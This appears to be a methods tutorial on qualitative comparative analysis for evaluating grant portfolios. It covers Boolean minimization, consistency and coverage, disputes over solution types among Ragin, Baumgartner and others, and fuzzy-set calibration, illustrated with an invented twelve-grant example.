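# Qualitative comparative analysis of grant portfolios: finding the combinations of conditions behind success

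## What qualitative comparative analysis is and what it asks of a set of grants

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method for comparing a small or medium number of cases to find which combinations of features go with a particular result. It began in comparative sociology, where the cases are often countries or historical events, and evaluators now use it on sets of funded projects. A funder with records of forty finished grants, some successful and some not, could use QCA to find which combinations of features went with success.

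In qualitative comparative analysis, a case is a unit being compared, here one grant. The outcome is the result to be explained, and a condition is a feature of a case that may help explain it, such as whether the lead researcher had run a project before. A configuration is a combination of conditions, each present or absent. Three conditions give eight possible configurations, and every further condition doubles the number.

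A funder might want to study a portfolio of AI alignment grants this way. These grants pay researchers or organisations to work on getting AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend. A grant may cover one person's salary for a few months or a team's work for several years. The outcome of interest might be that other researchers or AI companies later use the work.

### Where the method came from

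The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced QCA in *The Comparative Method* (1987). In his introduction to the 2014 edition, he described what led him to it. He had trained as a quantitative social scientist, but Barrington Moore's 1966 study of the origins of dictatorship and democracy shaped his thinking. Moore explained the histories of a few countries by combinations of earlier conditions rather than by the separate effects of variables. In the 1970s, Ragin and Daniel Chirot studied the Romanian peasant revolt of 1907 and found that its intensity varied from place to place with the combination of strong peasant tradition and the spread of markets into farming.

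To capture that in statistics they used an interaction effect, which lets the effect of one variable depend on the level of another. Ragin then spent years trying to make such models work with four, five or six conditions, and gave up. The interaction terms correlated so heavily with their components that researchers could often choose which interaction to report. He turned to Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, which he had read about as an adolescent. *The origins, development, and application of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Marx, Rihoux and Ragin, 2013) cites a Boolean study of discrimination that Ragin and two colleagues published in 1984, but dates the launch of the method to the 1987 book.

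That first version worked only with crisp sets, in which a country, for example, is either a democracy or not. In books published in 2000 and 2008, Ragin added fuzzy sets, in which a case can partly belong to a set, with a score anywhere from 0 to 1.

Evaluators were slow to take up QCA. In *Pathways to Change*, a guide for a Swedish expert group on aid, Befani (2016) recalled that a colleague wrote a two-page memo on its promise for evaluation in 2003, and that she tried it on a set of World Bank evaluations in 2004, with no follow-up. Interest grew after *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (2012), a study Befani co-wrote for the UK's Department for International Development (DFID), listed QCA among several newer methods that aid evaluators rarely used and could use more. By 2025, the bibliography kept by QCA's international research network held almost 2,500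 publications on QCA and related methods (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*).

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

QCA looks for two kinds of relation between conditions and an outcome. One is necessity. Suppose the outcome is that other researchers used a grant's work. If every grant in a portfolio with that outcome had released its code, then releasing code is a necessary condition in that portfolio. This would still be true if many other grants had released code that nobody used. It would be false only if researchers had used the work of a grant that kept its code private.

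Now suppose that every grant with both an experienced lead and a partner inside an AI company had its work used. That pairing is then a sufficient combination, even if some grants succeeded with neither. A grant that had both but whose work nobody used would be a counterexample.

Rubinson and Ragin describe necessary and sufficient conditions in terms of sets. If a condition is necessary, the cases with the outcome are a subset of the cases with the condition. If it is sufficient, the cases with the condition are a subset of the cases with the outcome. A correlation cannot distinguish the two because it is symmetric. It falls both when the condition appears without the outcome and when the outcome appears without the condition.

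Befani illustrates both relations with six real projects, five in East Africa and one in India, that encouraged the use of information technology to report broken water points. The outcome was whether repairs followed.

| Project | Enough funds | Clear responsibilities | Spare parts | Repairs made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Handpumps, Kenya | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maji Voice, Nairobi | yes | yes | yes | yes |
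| Next Drop, Bangalore | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maji Matone, Tanzania | no | no | yes | yes |
| Human Sensor Web, Zanzibar | no | yes | yes | no |
| M4W, Uganda | no | yes | no | no |

All four successful projects had spare parts, so spare parts are necessary for success within this set. They are not sufficient, because Human Sensor Web had them and the repairs did not happen. The three projects that had funds, clear responsibilities and spare parts all succeeded, so that combination is sufficient. It is not necessary, because Maji Matone got its repairs with spare parts alone.

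It is easy to read too much into six cases. Responsibilities were clear in three of the four successes and in both failures, so clarity was if anything a little rarer among the successes. Befani takes the three-to-one split among the successes to mean that clarity is three times more useful for repairs than its absence. Rubinson and Ragin would not treat three out of four as evidence of necessity, because they generally require at least nine in ten.

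### How this differs from a search for average effects

Most statistical evaluation estimates an average or net effect, which is how much a feature raises the chance of success across the whole set when everything else is held equal. Rubinson and Ragin say bluntly that QCA is the wrong technique for estimating such effects, and Befani agrees. QCA rests on three assumptions about causes that make an average less interesting.

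QCA is based partly on the idea that conditions work in combination. Suppose a funder gives mentors to half of its forty grantees. Among the newcomers, six of the ten with a mentor succeed, compared with two of the ten without. Among the veterans, who find the meetings a distraction, two of the ten with a mentor succeed, compared with six of the ten without. The average effect of mentoring is zero, although it mattered a good deal to both groups. A regression with a single interaction term would catch this, but Ragin's complaint was about longer combinations. QCA would find little in these numbers, since it is designed to find configurations whose cases nearly all share the outcome, and six in ten is far short of that. This could be a real limitation for research grants, many of which are gambles. DFID similarly noted that in aid, a set of causes may only raise the chance of an effect, even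 in favourable circumstances.

QCA also assumes equifinality, meaning that several routes can lead to the same outcome. Ragin illustrated this with an invented set of strikes. Some succeeded because the market for the product was booming and the union had a large strike fund. Others succeeded with a small fund and a credible threat of sympathy strikes from workers in related industries. A researcher looking for a single best explanation would have to drop one route or blur the two together. Similarly, applied research grants could easily succeed through industry partners, and theoretical ones through a well-known author.

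The remaining assumption is that the causes of failure are not the mirror image of the causes of success. Ragin originally offered a shortcut here, a rule of logic called De Morgan's law: take the formula for success, swap every "present" for "absent" and every "and" for "or", and vice versa. His strikes then fail in three situations:

- no boom and no threat of sympathy strikes
- no boom and a large strike fund
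- no threat of sympathy strikes and a small strike fund

Even in this simple example, a large strike fund is part of one route to success and one route to failure. The shortcut is safe here only because the invented data include strikes of all eight possible configurations. Real portfolios lack some configurations. If the formula for success covers only observed configurations, its logical opposite includes all the unobserved ones as well as the true failures.

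Rubinson and Ragin now call for a separate analysis of the cases without the outcome, arguing that what blocks an outcome usually differs from what produces it. For example, a grant may fail because the lead researcher took another job halfway through, a cause that would be unlikely to show up in a study of the successes alone.

### Why a grant feature is usually an INUS condition

If conditions combine and there are several routes to success, most single features of a grant will be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) called this kind of factor an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a combination that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. His example was a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started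 a fire. It was not sufficient, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. But it was an indispensable part of a set of circumstances that together were enough to cause the fire.

In his formal definition, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A alone nor X alone is sufficient. In the fire, A is the short circuit, X is the flammable material plus the missing sprinkler, and Y stands for all the other ways the house could have caught fire. The definition requires a complete list of routes to the result. No funder has one, so evaluators use the term more loosely.

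A large computing budget is a plausible INUS condition for an alignment grant's success. The budget achieves nothing by itself, but it may be enough when combined with a skilled engineer and a question that requires large experiments. Without it, the engineer can't run those experiments. A theoretical project, meanwhile, can succeed with no computing at all. The grant itself plays a similar role. DFID concluded that most development interventions are "contributory causes", which work only alongside other things such as capable institutions and cooperative stakeholders. It therefore recommended asking whether an intervention made a difference, instead of whether it worked, which is what evaluators often ask.

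Much of an INUS claim can come from outside the data, as the water projects show. Human Sensor Web differs from the three fully equipped projects only in lacking funds, and it failed, so Befani reasonably identifies funds as the INUS condition, meaning that they make the difference when parts are available and responsibilities are clear. But every project with enough funds succeeded, so the six cases don't rule out funds being sufficient alone. Only common sense about pumps does. The same kind of comparison between Human Sensor Web and Maji Matone would suggest that unclear responsibilities helped to get the pumps mended, because the only difference is that responsibilities were clear in Human Sensor Web, which failed. Befani treats Maji Matone as a different kind of success that needs its own explanation, which is probably right, but finding that explanation would require looking at the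 project itself.

### The stages of a study

Guides divide the work differently. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative comparative analysis*, an online guide for evaluators, has four phases, and Befani has eight steps. The core is the same:

1. Theory: the evaluator defines the outcome and picks a handful of conditions that, on some account of how the grants work, could explain it.
2. Choice of cases: the evaluator selects grants that could all have had the outcome, including ones that did not.
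3. Calibration: for each condition and for the outcome, the evaluator sets rules that turn the evidence about a grant into a membership score.
4. Truth table: software sorts the grants into a table with one row for each possible configuration.
5. Minimization: software compares the rows that share an outcome and strips out conditions that make no difference.
6. Return to the cases: the evaluator goes back to individual grants to see whether the surviving combinations make sense of what happened in them.

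In practice, evaluators don't always follow the steps in order. When two grants have the same configuration but opposite outcomes, the evaluator goes back to look for a missing condition or a scoring mistake. Befani warns that nobody can predict how many rounds this will take or what they will cost.

The second stage needs care. A travel bursary could never have produced a widely used research tool, so the evaluator can't learn from it why some research grants did. Ragin pointed out that such irrelevant cases can make a theory look better supported in a conventional analysis, because they score low on both the causes and the outcome and so inflate the correlation. The evaluator may also have too few relevant failures to study, and Befani notes that commissioners are sometimes unwilling to disclose information about their less successful projects.

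Every grant also needs a score on every condition, because QCA cannot handle missing data. When Rubinson and Ragin analysed interviews with 49 women whom the US had sent back to Mexico, missing answers reduced the set to 39. They left out income because including it would have meant dropping seven more women. Old grant files are likely to have similar gaps.

Rubinson and Ragin think QCA suits 10 to 50 cases best, while Befani would use it with as few as three to five. BetterEvaluation cites a 2012 survey of published applications in which the medians were 22 cases and six conditions. Six conditions make 64 possible configurations, so a study with 22 cases and six conditions would have at least 42 configurations without a case.

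Evaluators disagree about how well a finished analysis supports causal claims. Befani holds that QCA can test such claims without an estimate of what would have happened without the project. BetterEvaluation reports that some evaluators think this makes the mistake of inferring causation from correlation. Rubinson and Ragin are closer to the sceptics, even though Ragin invented the method. They call QCA descriptive and hold that causal inference is possible only at the level of the individual case. On their view, a funder who finds that experienced leads with industry partners always succeeded would still have to read the files and talk to the grantees to learn whether the partners contributed to that success.

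## A crisp-set analysis worked through on twelve grants

Suppose a funder has closed twelve research grants and wants to know what the successful ones had in common. This is an invented portfolio, small enough to analyse by hand. A grant counts as a success if people outside the project used its result. The funder chooses three conditions:

- E: the lead researcher was experienced.
- M: the project had a mentor.
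- F: the funding lasted a year or more.

The conditions and the outcome are all crisp sets, so every grant scores 1 or 0 on each. An eleven-month grant and a three-week grant both score 0 on F.

### The truth table

With three conditions, the truth table has eight rows, including any that no grant fits. The digits in the row labels below stand for E, M and F in that order, so 110 means an experienced lead with a mentor and less than a year of funding.

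| Row | Experienced lead (E) | Mentor (M) | A year or more (F) | Grants | Successes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 0 | – | – |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | no | no | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |

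Seven of the twelve grants succeeded. In a crisp-set analysis, a row's consistency is the share of its grants that succeeded. The evaluator has to set a minimum consistency for a row to count as sufficient for success. Rubinson and Ragin recommend at least 0.80 when the cases are collective bodies such as organisations or countries, and at least 0.75 when they are individual people, who vary more. They add that small studies often use 0.90, 0.95 or 1. The choice makes no difference yet, because every row with grants in it has a consistency of either 1 or 0.

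The table treats the three grants in row 111 as identical, although they may have had different topics and budgets. Which grants look alike depends on the chosen conditions. Befani shows this with an evaluation of budget support (aid that donors pay directly into a government's budget) in 14 countries. With four conditions, Malawi was the only country in its row. When she dropped one condition, gender-sensitive indicators in the main planning document, Malawi joined Ethiopia, Mozambique and Tanzania, and the number of empty rows fell from seven out of sixteen to one out of eight.

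### Merging the successful rows

Rows 111, 110 and 011 are each sufficient for success. Boolean minimization shortens this list by comparing rows in pairs. Two rows merge if they have the same outcome and differ in exactly one condition, because that condition made no difference while the others stayed the same.

1. Rows 111 and 110 differ only in F. Grants with an experienced lead and a mentor succeeded whether the funding was long or short, so F drops out and leaves "E and M".
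2. Rows 111 and 011 differ only in E. Grants with a mentor and long funding succeeded whether or not the lead was experienced, which leaves "M and F".
3. Rows 110 and 011 differ in both E and F, so they can't merge.
4. "E and M" and "M and F" contain different conditions, so they can't merge either, and the procedure stops.

The answer is "E and M, or M and F". QCA papers usually write this as E\*M + M\*F, with a star for "and" and a plus sign for "or". Row 111 went into both mergers, which is allowed because a grant can meet both successful combinations at once.

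Each elimination holds only in its own context. Funding length (F) dropped out for grants with an experienced lead and a mentor, but it may still matter for a newcomer with a mentor, and it remains part of the other combination.

### Consistency and coverage

The consistency of a whole combination is the share of grants with it that succeeded. Its coverage is the share of all successes that it accounts for. Five grants had both an experienced lead and a mentor, three in row 111 and two in row 110. All five succeeded, so "E and M" has a consistency of 5/5, or 1. There were seven successes, so its coverage is 5/7, or 0.71. "M and F" has the same scores, from rows 111 and 011.

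These are raw coverages, and they add up to more than 1 because the three grants in row 111 count towards both combinations. Unique coverage leaves out this overlap. The two successes in row 110 belong only to "E and M", so its unique coverage is 2/7, or 0.29. "M and F" has the same unique coverage because of the two successes in row 011. Together the combinations cover all seven successes.

A combination with very low unique coverage adds little to the explanation. When Rubinson and Ragin analysed other researchers' interviews with women whom the US had sent back to Mexico, three of the seven combinations in one solution had a unique coverage of zero, because other combinations already covered all their cases.

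To test whether a condition is necessary, the evaluator calculates consistency as the share of successful grants that had the condition. Coverage is the success rate among grants that had the condition. The test for sufficiency uses the same two fractions with the names swapped.

| Condition | Consistency as a necessary condition | Coverage as a necessary condition |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced lead (E) | 5 of 7 successes (0.71) | 5 of 8 grants (0.63) |
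| Mentor (M) | 7 of 7 successes (1) | 7 of 7 grants (1) |
| A year or more (F) | 5 of 7 successes (0.71) | 5 of 8 grants (0.63) |

Legewie (2013), in *An Introduction to Applied Data Analysis with Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, asks for a consistency above 0.9 and a coverage above 0.5. Only M passes. But the coverage test is weaker than it looks. If all twelve grantees had signed a contract, the contract would have a consistency of 1, because every successful grant had one, and a coverage of 0.58, because seven of the twelve grants succeeded. It would pass both tests, although a feature that every grant shares can't explain why only some succeeded.

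### What the empty row does

All seven grants with a mentor succeeded and all five without one failed, yet minimization produced two longer combinations instead of the mentor alone (M). This happened because the funder has never made a grant that falls in row 010, which covers projects with a mentor but neither an experienced lead nor a year of funding. The procedure can shorten the answer to M only if all four rows with a mentor contain successes, and only three do.

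QCA researchers call an empty row a logical remainder, and the general shortage of observed configurations limited diversity. Glaesser (2022), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, gives three possible reasons for limited diversity. The conditions may affect one another, as when strong left-wing parties only arise where unions are already strong. A configuration may be logically impossible. Or there may be too few cases to fill the table. Row 010 could be empty because programme staff only offered mentors to newcomers on longer grants, or because there are only twelve grants.

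QCA offers three solutions, which differ in how they treat empty rows:

| Solution | Treatment of row 010 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative (also called complex) | Makes no use of it | E and M, or M and F |
| Parsimonious | Assumes success, because this shortens the answer | M |
| Intermediate | Assumes success only if theory supports it | E and M, or M and F |

The merging above produced the conservative solution. As Glaesser points out, this solution in effect treats mentor-only grants as if they would fail.

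For the parsimonious solution, the software treats any empty row as a success if doing so shortens the answer, whether or not the evaluator finds that assumption plausible. Row 010 then merges with row 110 into "M and not F". Rows 111 and 011 have already merged into "M and F", so funding length also drops out, leaving only M.

For the intermediate solution, the evaluator tells the software in advance whether the presence or absence of each condition should help. This funder expects experience and longer funding to help. The successful grants most like a mentor-only grant (row 010) are those in row 110, which also had an experienced lead, and those in row 011, which also had longer funding. A mentor-only grant lacks the extra condition that the funder expects to help in each case, so their success is no reason to expect it to succeed. Ragin calls the assumption that it would succeed a difficult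 counterfactual, and the intermediate solution excludes it. If row 010 had contained only successes and row 110 had been empty, assuming success in row 110 would have been an easy counterfactual, because adding an experienced lead to a project that already works should do no harm.

The intermediate solution depends on the funder's theory. A funder who thinks mentors help newcomers more than veterans might enter the absence of experience as the helpful state. Success in row 010 then becomes an easy assumption, and the intermediate solution shrinks to M alone. Glaesser objects that such expectations assume a condition has the same direction of effect whatever the other conditions are. That assumption fits poorly with a method designed to study how conditions work in combination.

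The same thing happens with real data in Befani's three-condition table. All eight countries with a gender working group succeeded, but each also had at least one of the other two conditions. If the evaluator assumes that a country with a working group would have succeeded without either, the working group is sufficient by itself. Otherwise, it is sufficient only when combined with at least one of the other conditions.

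How much this matters depends on what the funder wants to do next. If the programme has closed for good, the choice matters little, because M and the longer answer describe the same seven successes and Glaesser would accept either as correct. It matters more if a newcomer applies for six months of funding with a mentor, because M predicts success and the longer answer doesn't cover that combination, which none of the twelve grants had. The best remedy might be to make the grant and see. If it succeeds, all three solutions become M, and if it fails, all three become "E and M, or M and F". But the whole answer would then depend uncomfortably on the outcome of one grant.

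### When one grant changes its result

Suppose the funder finds that nobody outside the project used the result of one of the three grants in row 111. The row then has two successes out of three, a consistency of 0.67, which is below both of Rubinson and Ragin's minimums. It is now a contradictory row, meaning its grants share a configuration but not an outcome, and the software no longer counts it as sufficient for success.

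Only rows 110 and 011 are left. They can't merge because they differ in two conditions, so the conservative solution is "E and M and not F, or M and F and not E". For the parsimonious solution, the software again treats the empty row, 010, as a success. That row merges with row 110 into "M and not F" and with row 011 into "M and not E". Taken literally, "M and not E" means that a grant with a mentor and an inexperienced lead researcher will succeed.

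There is almost no evidence for this. Among mentored projects with long funding, newcomers succeeded two times out of two and experienced leads two times out of three. The difference is one failed grant, but it is enough for the threshold to count row 011 as a success and row 111 as a failure. The two rows differ only in E, so the software keeps the absence of experience as the condition that separates them. Comparing rows 111 and 110 makes short funding look useful in the same way.

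The funder's theoretical expectations can't remove the two odd absences from the solution, because they apply only to empty rows and row 111 has three grants in it. The intermediate solution is therefore the same as the conservative one.

The original answers would still meet the 0.80 threshold if the evaluator tested them directly. M has six successes out of seven (0.86), and "E and M" and "M and F" each have four out of five (0.80). The software no longer produces them because it applies the threshold to single rows before it merges any. A drop in coverage gives some warning, as the new parsimonious solution covers only four of the six remaining successes and leaves out the two successful grants in row 111.

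Michael Baumgartner (2021), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, found similar jumps in artificial fuzzy-set data for which he knew the right answer. One true route to the outcome was D present and C absent. With a threshold of 0.85, the parsimonious solution was exactly that route. At 0.865 the software returned two rival solutions, both containing conditions that didn't belong, and at 0.75 it returned D alone. An evaluator who didn't know the answer would have had no obvious reason to prefer 0.85 to 0.865.

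Rubinson and Ragin treat a contradictory row as a reason to go back to the cases, and suggest three possible explanations for it.

The odd result may be due to chance, in which case the evaluator can accept the row as "almost always" sufficient if it meets the threshold. In a small portfolio it rarely will. A row with one failure needs at least four grants to meet a threshold of 0.75, and at least five to meet 0.80. No row here has more than three, so a row can meet either threshold only if all its grants succeeded.

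The contradiction may be a scoring mistake. Perhaps the failed project's mentor met the grantee once and then disappeared. If so, the grant should be rescored into row 101, where every other grant also failed, and the contradiction goes away. But the evaluator may look for absent mentors only among the grants that don't fit, so the same check should cover the successful grants too.

Or the analysis may lack a condition that matters, such as whether the lead researcher stayed to the end. Adding it would double the table to sixteen rows, of which these twelve grants could fill at most eleven. An irrelevant condition can also easily seem to work by chance. A yes-or-no feature assigned to the grants by coin flips has a one in four chance of separating the failed grant from the other two in its row. An evaluator who tries six such features has an 82% chance of finding at least one that does. The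 new condition should therefore have some support from the grant files or earlier research, besides removing the contradiction.

If none of these explanations holds up, the row stays contradictory. Befani recommends that evaluators disclose their cut-off points and ideally compare the tables that different cut-offs produce. In this example, that comparison would expose the problem. Baumgartner, in *Parsimony and Causality*, calls the word "contradictory" very misleading, because a mixed row only means that the configuration is sufficient for neither success nor failure, which breaks no rule of logic.

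### The dispute over causal readings

With the original data, in which all three grants in row 111 succeeded, the parsimonious solution is M, and the other two solutions are both "E and M, or M and F". Methodologists have argued for years about which solution an evaluator may interpret as causal.

Baumgartner answers that only the parsimonious solution qualifies. He starts from Mackie's INUS account, which defines a cause as an indispensable part of a sufficient combination. If the combination is still sufficient after an evaluator removes a condition, that condition made no difference and is not a cause. Suppose that countries with a high national income, strong left-wing parties and a small foreign population always have a high level of education. Adding a blond prime minister to these conditions gives a combination that is also sufficient, but the prime minister's hair colour is not a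 cause because the other three conditions are sufficient without it.

The twelve grants allow a direct check of this argument, by comparing rows that differ in a single condition:

| Condition | Comparisons with grants on both sides | Comparisons in which the outcome changed |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced lead (E) | 3 | 0 |
| Mentor (M) | 3 | 3 |
| A year or more (F) | 3 | 0 |

Each condition has a fourth comparison that involves the empty row. E and F are in the conservative solution only because that comparison is missing, so it would be a mistake to infer from "E and M" that experience contributed to these successes. Baumgartner's argument is strong in this case.

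Baumgartner also tested the solutions on a causal structure he had made up. In it, a high level of education had exactly two causes, a high share of native population and a high national income. Strong unions and a high native share each produced strong left-wing parties, which had no effect on education. He gave QCA perfect data from this structure, covering every possible configuration. The conservative solution included unions and left-wing parties, while the parsimonious solution contained only the two true causes. He and the methodologist Alrik Thiem later defended the same conclusion with simulations in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*.

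Baumgartner acknowledges that to reach the right answer, the software had to treat six empty rows as successes, and five of those rows were impossible. Some combined a high native share with weak left-wing parties, although in his structure a high native share always produces strong ones. He blames the minimization procedure, which can remove a condition only by finding a partner row that differs in that condition alone. His alternative, Coincidence Analysis, finds the shortest sufficient combinations without filling in empty rows. On the twelve grants, it could accept M because every mentored grant succeeded, without any assumption about grants that had only a mentor.

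Ragin was unwilling to let the software make such assumptions without review. He wrote that parsimonious solutions may be "unrealistically parsimonious due to the incorporation of difficult counterfactuals". In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, Cooper and Glaesser (2015) go through the example that he and others have used most, Olav Schram Stokke's study of attempts to shame countries into better fishing practices. Stokke's ten cases filled only eight of the 32 rows that five conditions produce.

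In all five successful cases, the critics could point to explicit advice from the fishing regime's own scientists. Scientific advice nevertheless vanished from the parsimonious solution, in which shaming works in two situations:

- The change is not inconvenient for the target.
- The target needs future deals under the regime and would also pay a political price at home for refusing.

To reach that result, the software had treated sixteen empty rows as successes, including ten in which scientific advice was absent. Ragin's intermediate solution restores scientific advice as a condition in both routes.

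The mentor condition can drop out of the twelve-grant analysis in the same way. If we keep the recoded failure in row 111 and ignore any row with fewer than two grants, a cut-off that Befani illustrates on her 14 countries, three of the failed rows count as empty and the software can treat them as successes. The parsimonious solution then becomes "not E, or not F", which leaves out mentors even though all six successful projects had one.

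The political scientists Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann proposed a rule against this. The evaluator first looks for necessary conditions, and then never assumes success in a row that lacks one. For Stokke's data, the rule gives the same answer as Ragin's intermediate solution. Cooper and Glaesser object that the rule is dangerous when the data are limited. Every failure in Stokke's study involved an inconvenient change, so by the same reasoning a convenient change must always succeed. A convenient change without scientific advice would then have to succeed because it is convenient, and fail because it lacks a condition necessary for success. The contradiction disappears only if none of the eight configurations of this type can exist, and Cooper and Glaesser see no obvious reason to believe that.

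Their objection also applies to the twelve grants. Every failed project lacked a mentor. If lacking a mentor is necessary for failure, then mentor-only grants must succeed, and the rule settles the empty row in favour of M before the funder has made any such grant.

Adrian Dușa, who wrote QCA software with Thiem, defends the intermediate solution on different grounds. In *Critical Tension* (2022), he argues that sufficiency and parsimony conflict, and that the best solution accommodates both. He wants a combination in a solution to guarantee the outcome. On this view, M is inadequate because it covers mentor-only grants, which the funder knows nothing about, whereas every observed grant with both E and M succeeded.

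Baumgartner replies that no short list of conditions can guarantee anything in social life. In January 2020, according to the best economic models, all the causes of global growth were in place, and then the pandemic came. The criticism of the word "guarantee" seems right, but a weaker version of Dușa's point still holds. A funder may reasonably put more trust in a combination with a record of success than in one that includes an untried kind of grant.

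The two camps are partly answering different questions. Thomann and Maggetti (2017) distinguish an approach that looks for redundancy-free models from one that looks for results with a substantive interpretation. As Baumgartner describes it, a solution in the redundancy-free approach may contain only true causes, even if the combination isn't enough to secure the outcome. In the substantive approach, the combination must be enough, but some of its conditions may be redundant. COMPASSS's *Special issue of Quality & Quantity on QCA and causation* (2021) introduces six articles on the subject, but they did not settle the disagreement. A year later, Glaesser concluded that no solution type is clearly superior in every situation.

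For the invented funder, M is the answer to what made a difference, and "E and M, or M and F" is the answer to which kinds of grant have a good record. Giving both answers is broadly consistent with Rubinson and Ragin's advice to always report the parsimonious solution and at least one other. For the main interpretation, they prefer the intermediate solution when earlier research gives clear expectations, and the conservative one when it doesn't.

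Baumgartner's case for the parsimonious solution also depends on good data, as he says. With one grant recoded, the absence of experience meets his test for a difference-maker, because row 011 counts as a success and row 111 does not. Under his theory, the solution can be read causally only if the scoring is sound and no important cause is missing, and a funder can rarely be sure of either.

### Explaining the failures

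To find out why five grants failed, the funder has to run the analysis again with failure as the outcome. All four rows without a mentor contain grants, and all of those grants failed. Rows 101 and 100 merge into "E and not M", rows 001 and 000 merge into "not E and not M", and these two expressions merge into "not M", which covers all five failures and needs no assumption about the empty row. Rubinson and Ragin note that the chosen conditions sometimes explain failure better than success, and here explaining failure at least takes less argument.

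De Morgan's law, a shortcut for turning a formula for success into one for failure, gives a different result. It turns "E and M, or M and F" into "no mentor, or neither experience nor long funding". The added clause predicts failure for grants with only a mentor, which the funder has never made. Befani accepts the shortcut for simple tests of necessity and sufficiency, but warns that it often does not hold after minimization because of limited diversity.

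With the recoded grant, the shortcut gives a misleading explanation of failure. The opposite of "M and not F, or M and not E" is "no mentor, or both experience and long funding". But two of the five grants with an experienced lead and long funding succeeded, and two of the three that failed had no mentor, which is enough to explain their failure. A separate analysis of failure avoids this mistake. Only one of the three grants in row 111 failed, a consistency of 0.33, so the row doesn't count as sufficient for failure either. The answer is still "not M", which now covers five of the six failures. The sixth is the recoded grant, and the evaluator would have to read its file to explain why it failed.

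## Fuzzy sets: grading how far a grant meets a condition

Crisp scores can't separate an eleven-month grant from a three-week one, and they must score a mentor who met the grantee only once the same as either a mentor who stayed or no mentor at all. Fuzzy sets let the evaluator record such differences with a membership score from 0, fully outside the set, to 1, fully inside it. The eleven-month grant might score 0.4 in the set of long grants, and the three-week grant 0.

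The crossover is a score of 0.5, where a case is no more in the set than out of it. Legewie treats differences between cases on opposite sides of the crossover as differences in kind, and differences between cases on the same side as differences in degree. Leads who score 0.6 and 0.9 for experience are both experienced, one more than the other, while a lead who scores 0.4 is not. A score of 0.6 means the lead has somewhat more than half of what full membership requires, not that there is a 60% chance the lead is experienced.

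### From scores to a truth-table row

Three rules combine the scores:

- "Not" is 1 minus the score.
- "And" is the minimum of the scores, so a grant belongs to a combination only as far as it meets the weakest part.
- "Or" is the maximum of the scores.

Suppose a grant scores 0.8 for an experienced lead (E), 0.6 for a mentor (M) and 0.3 for a year or more of funding (F). Its membership is 0.6 in "E and M", 0.8 in "E or F" and 0.7 in "not F". When every score is 0 or 1, the rules give the same answers as ordinary logic.

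The same rules give the grant some membership in all eight rows of the truth table:

| Row (E, M, F) | Scores to compare | Membership (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 110 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 101 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 011 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 010 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 001 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 000 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.2 |

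The grant's membership is above 0.5 only in row 110, so the software assigns it to that row. Every grant has exactly one such row unless it scores exactly 0.5 on some condition, in which case it has none and can't be assigned to a row.

The software then calculates each row's consistency from all the grants, including those it assigned to other rows. Minimization proceeds exactly as it does with crisp sets. Rutten (2025) points out in *Making degreeness count in QCA* that the degrees of membership play no part in minimization.

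### Two ways to calibrate

Calibration can start from written definitions. An evaluator who has read the files might score mentoring on a four-point scale:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| 1 | A mentor met the grantee at least monthly throughout the project |
| 0.67 | A mentor met the grantee at least monthly for half of the project or more, but not throughout |
| 0.33 | A mentor met the grantee at least once, but fell short of monthly meetings for half of the project |
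| 0 | No mentor ever met the grantee |

The grant whose mentor disappeared after one meeting now scores 0.33 for mentoring. The line between 0.33 and 0.67 needs the most careful wording, because it decides which row of the truth table a grant goes into. An evaluation of twenty climate research projects also used four-point scales.

A scale like this has no score of 0.5, which is an advantage. Rutten warns against converting the five answers of a survey question mechanically into 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 and 1, because everyone who chose the neutral answer would drop out of the truth table. The evaluator should decide whether a neutral answer belongs above or below 0.5.

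For numerical data, evaluators often use Ragin's direct method. The evaluator picks three anchors: the values for full non-membership, the crossover point and full membership. For example, if the outcome is that a grant's work was widely used, and the evidence is a count of uses by outside researchers, the evaluator might set the anchors at 0, 10 and 50 uses.

The method first turns the count into log-odds, the natural logarithm of membership divided by non-membership:

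- Above the crossover: log-odds = 3 × (count − 10) / (50 − 10)
- Below the crossover: log-odds = 3 × (count − 10) / (10 − 0)

It then converts the log-odds into a membership score:

membership = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A grant with 20 outside uses has log-odds of 3 × 10 / 40, or 0.75, which gives a membership of 0.68. A grant with five has log-odds of 3 × (−5) / 10, or −1.5, which gives 0.18.

| Outside uses | Log-odds | Membership |
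|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 9 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.95 |

The multiplier of 3 puts the outer anchors at 0.05 and 0.95, so even a grant that nobody used is very slightly a member of the set. A grant with exactly ten uses scores 0.5. A crossover of 9.5 or 10.5 would be better, because uses are counted in whole numbers and no grant could then score exactly 0.5.

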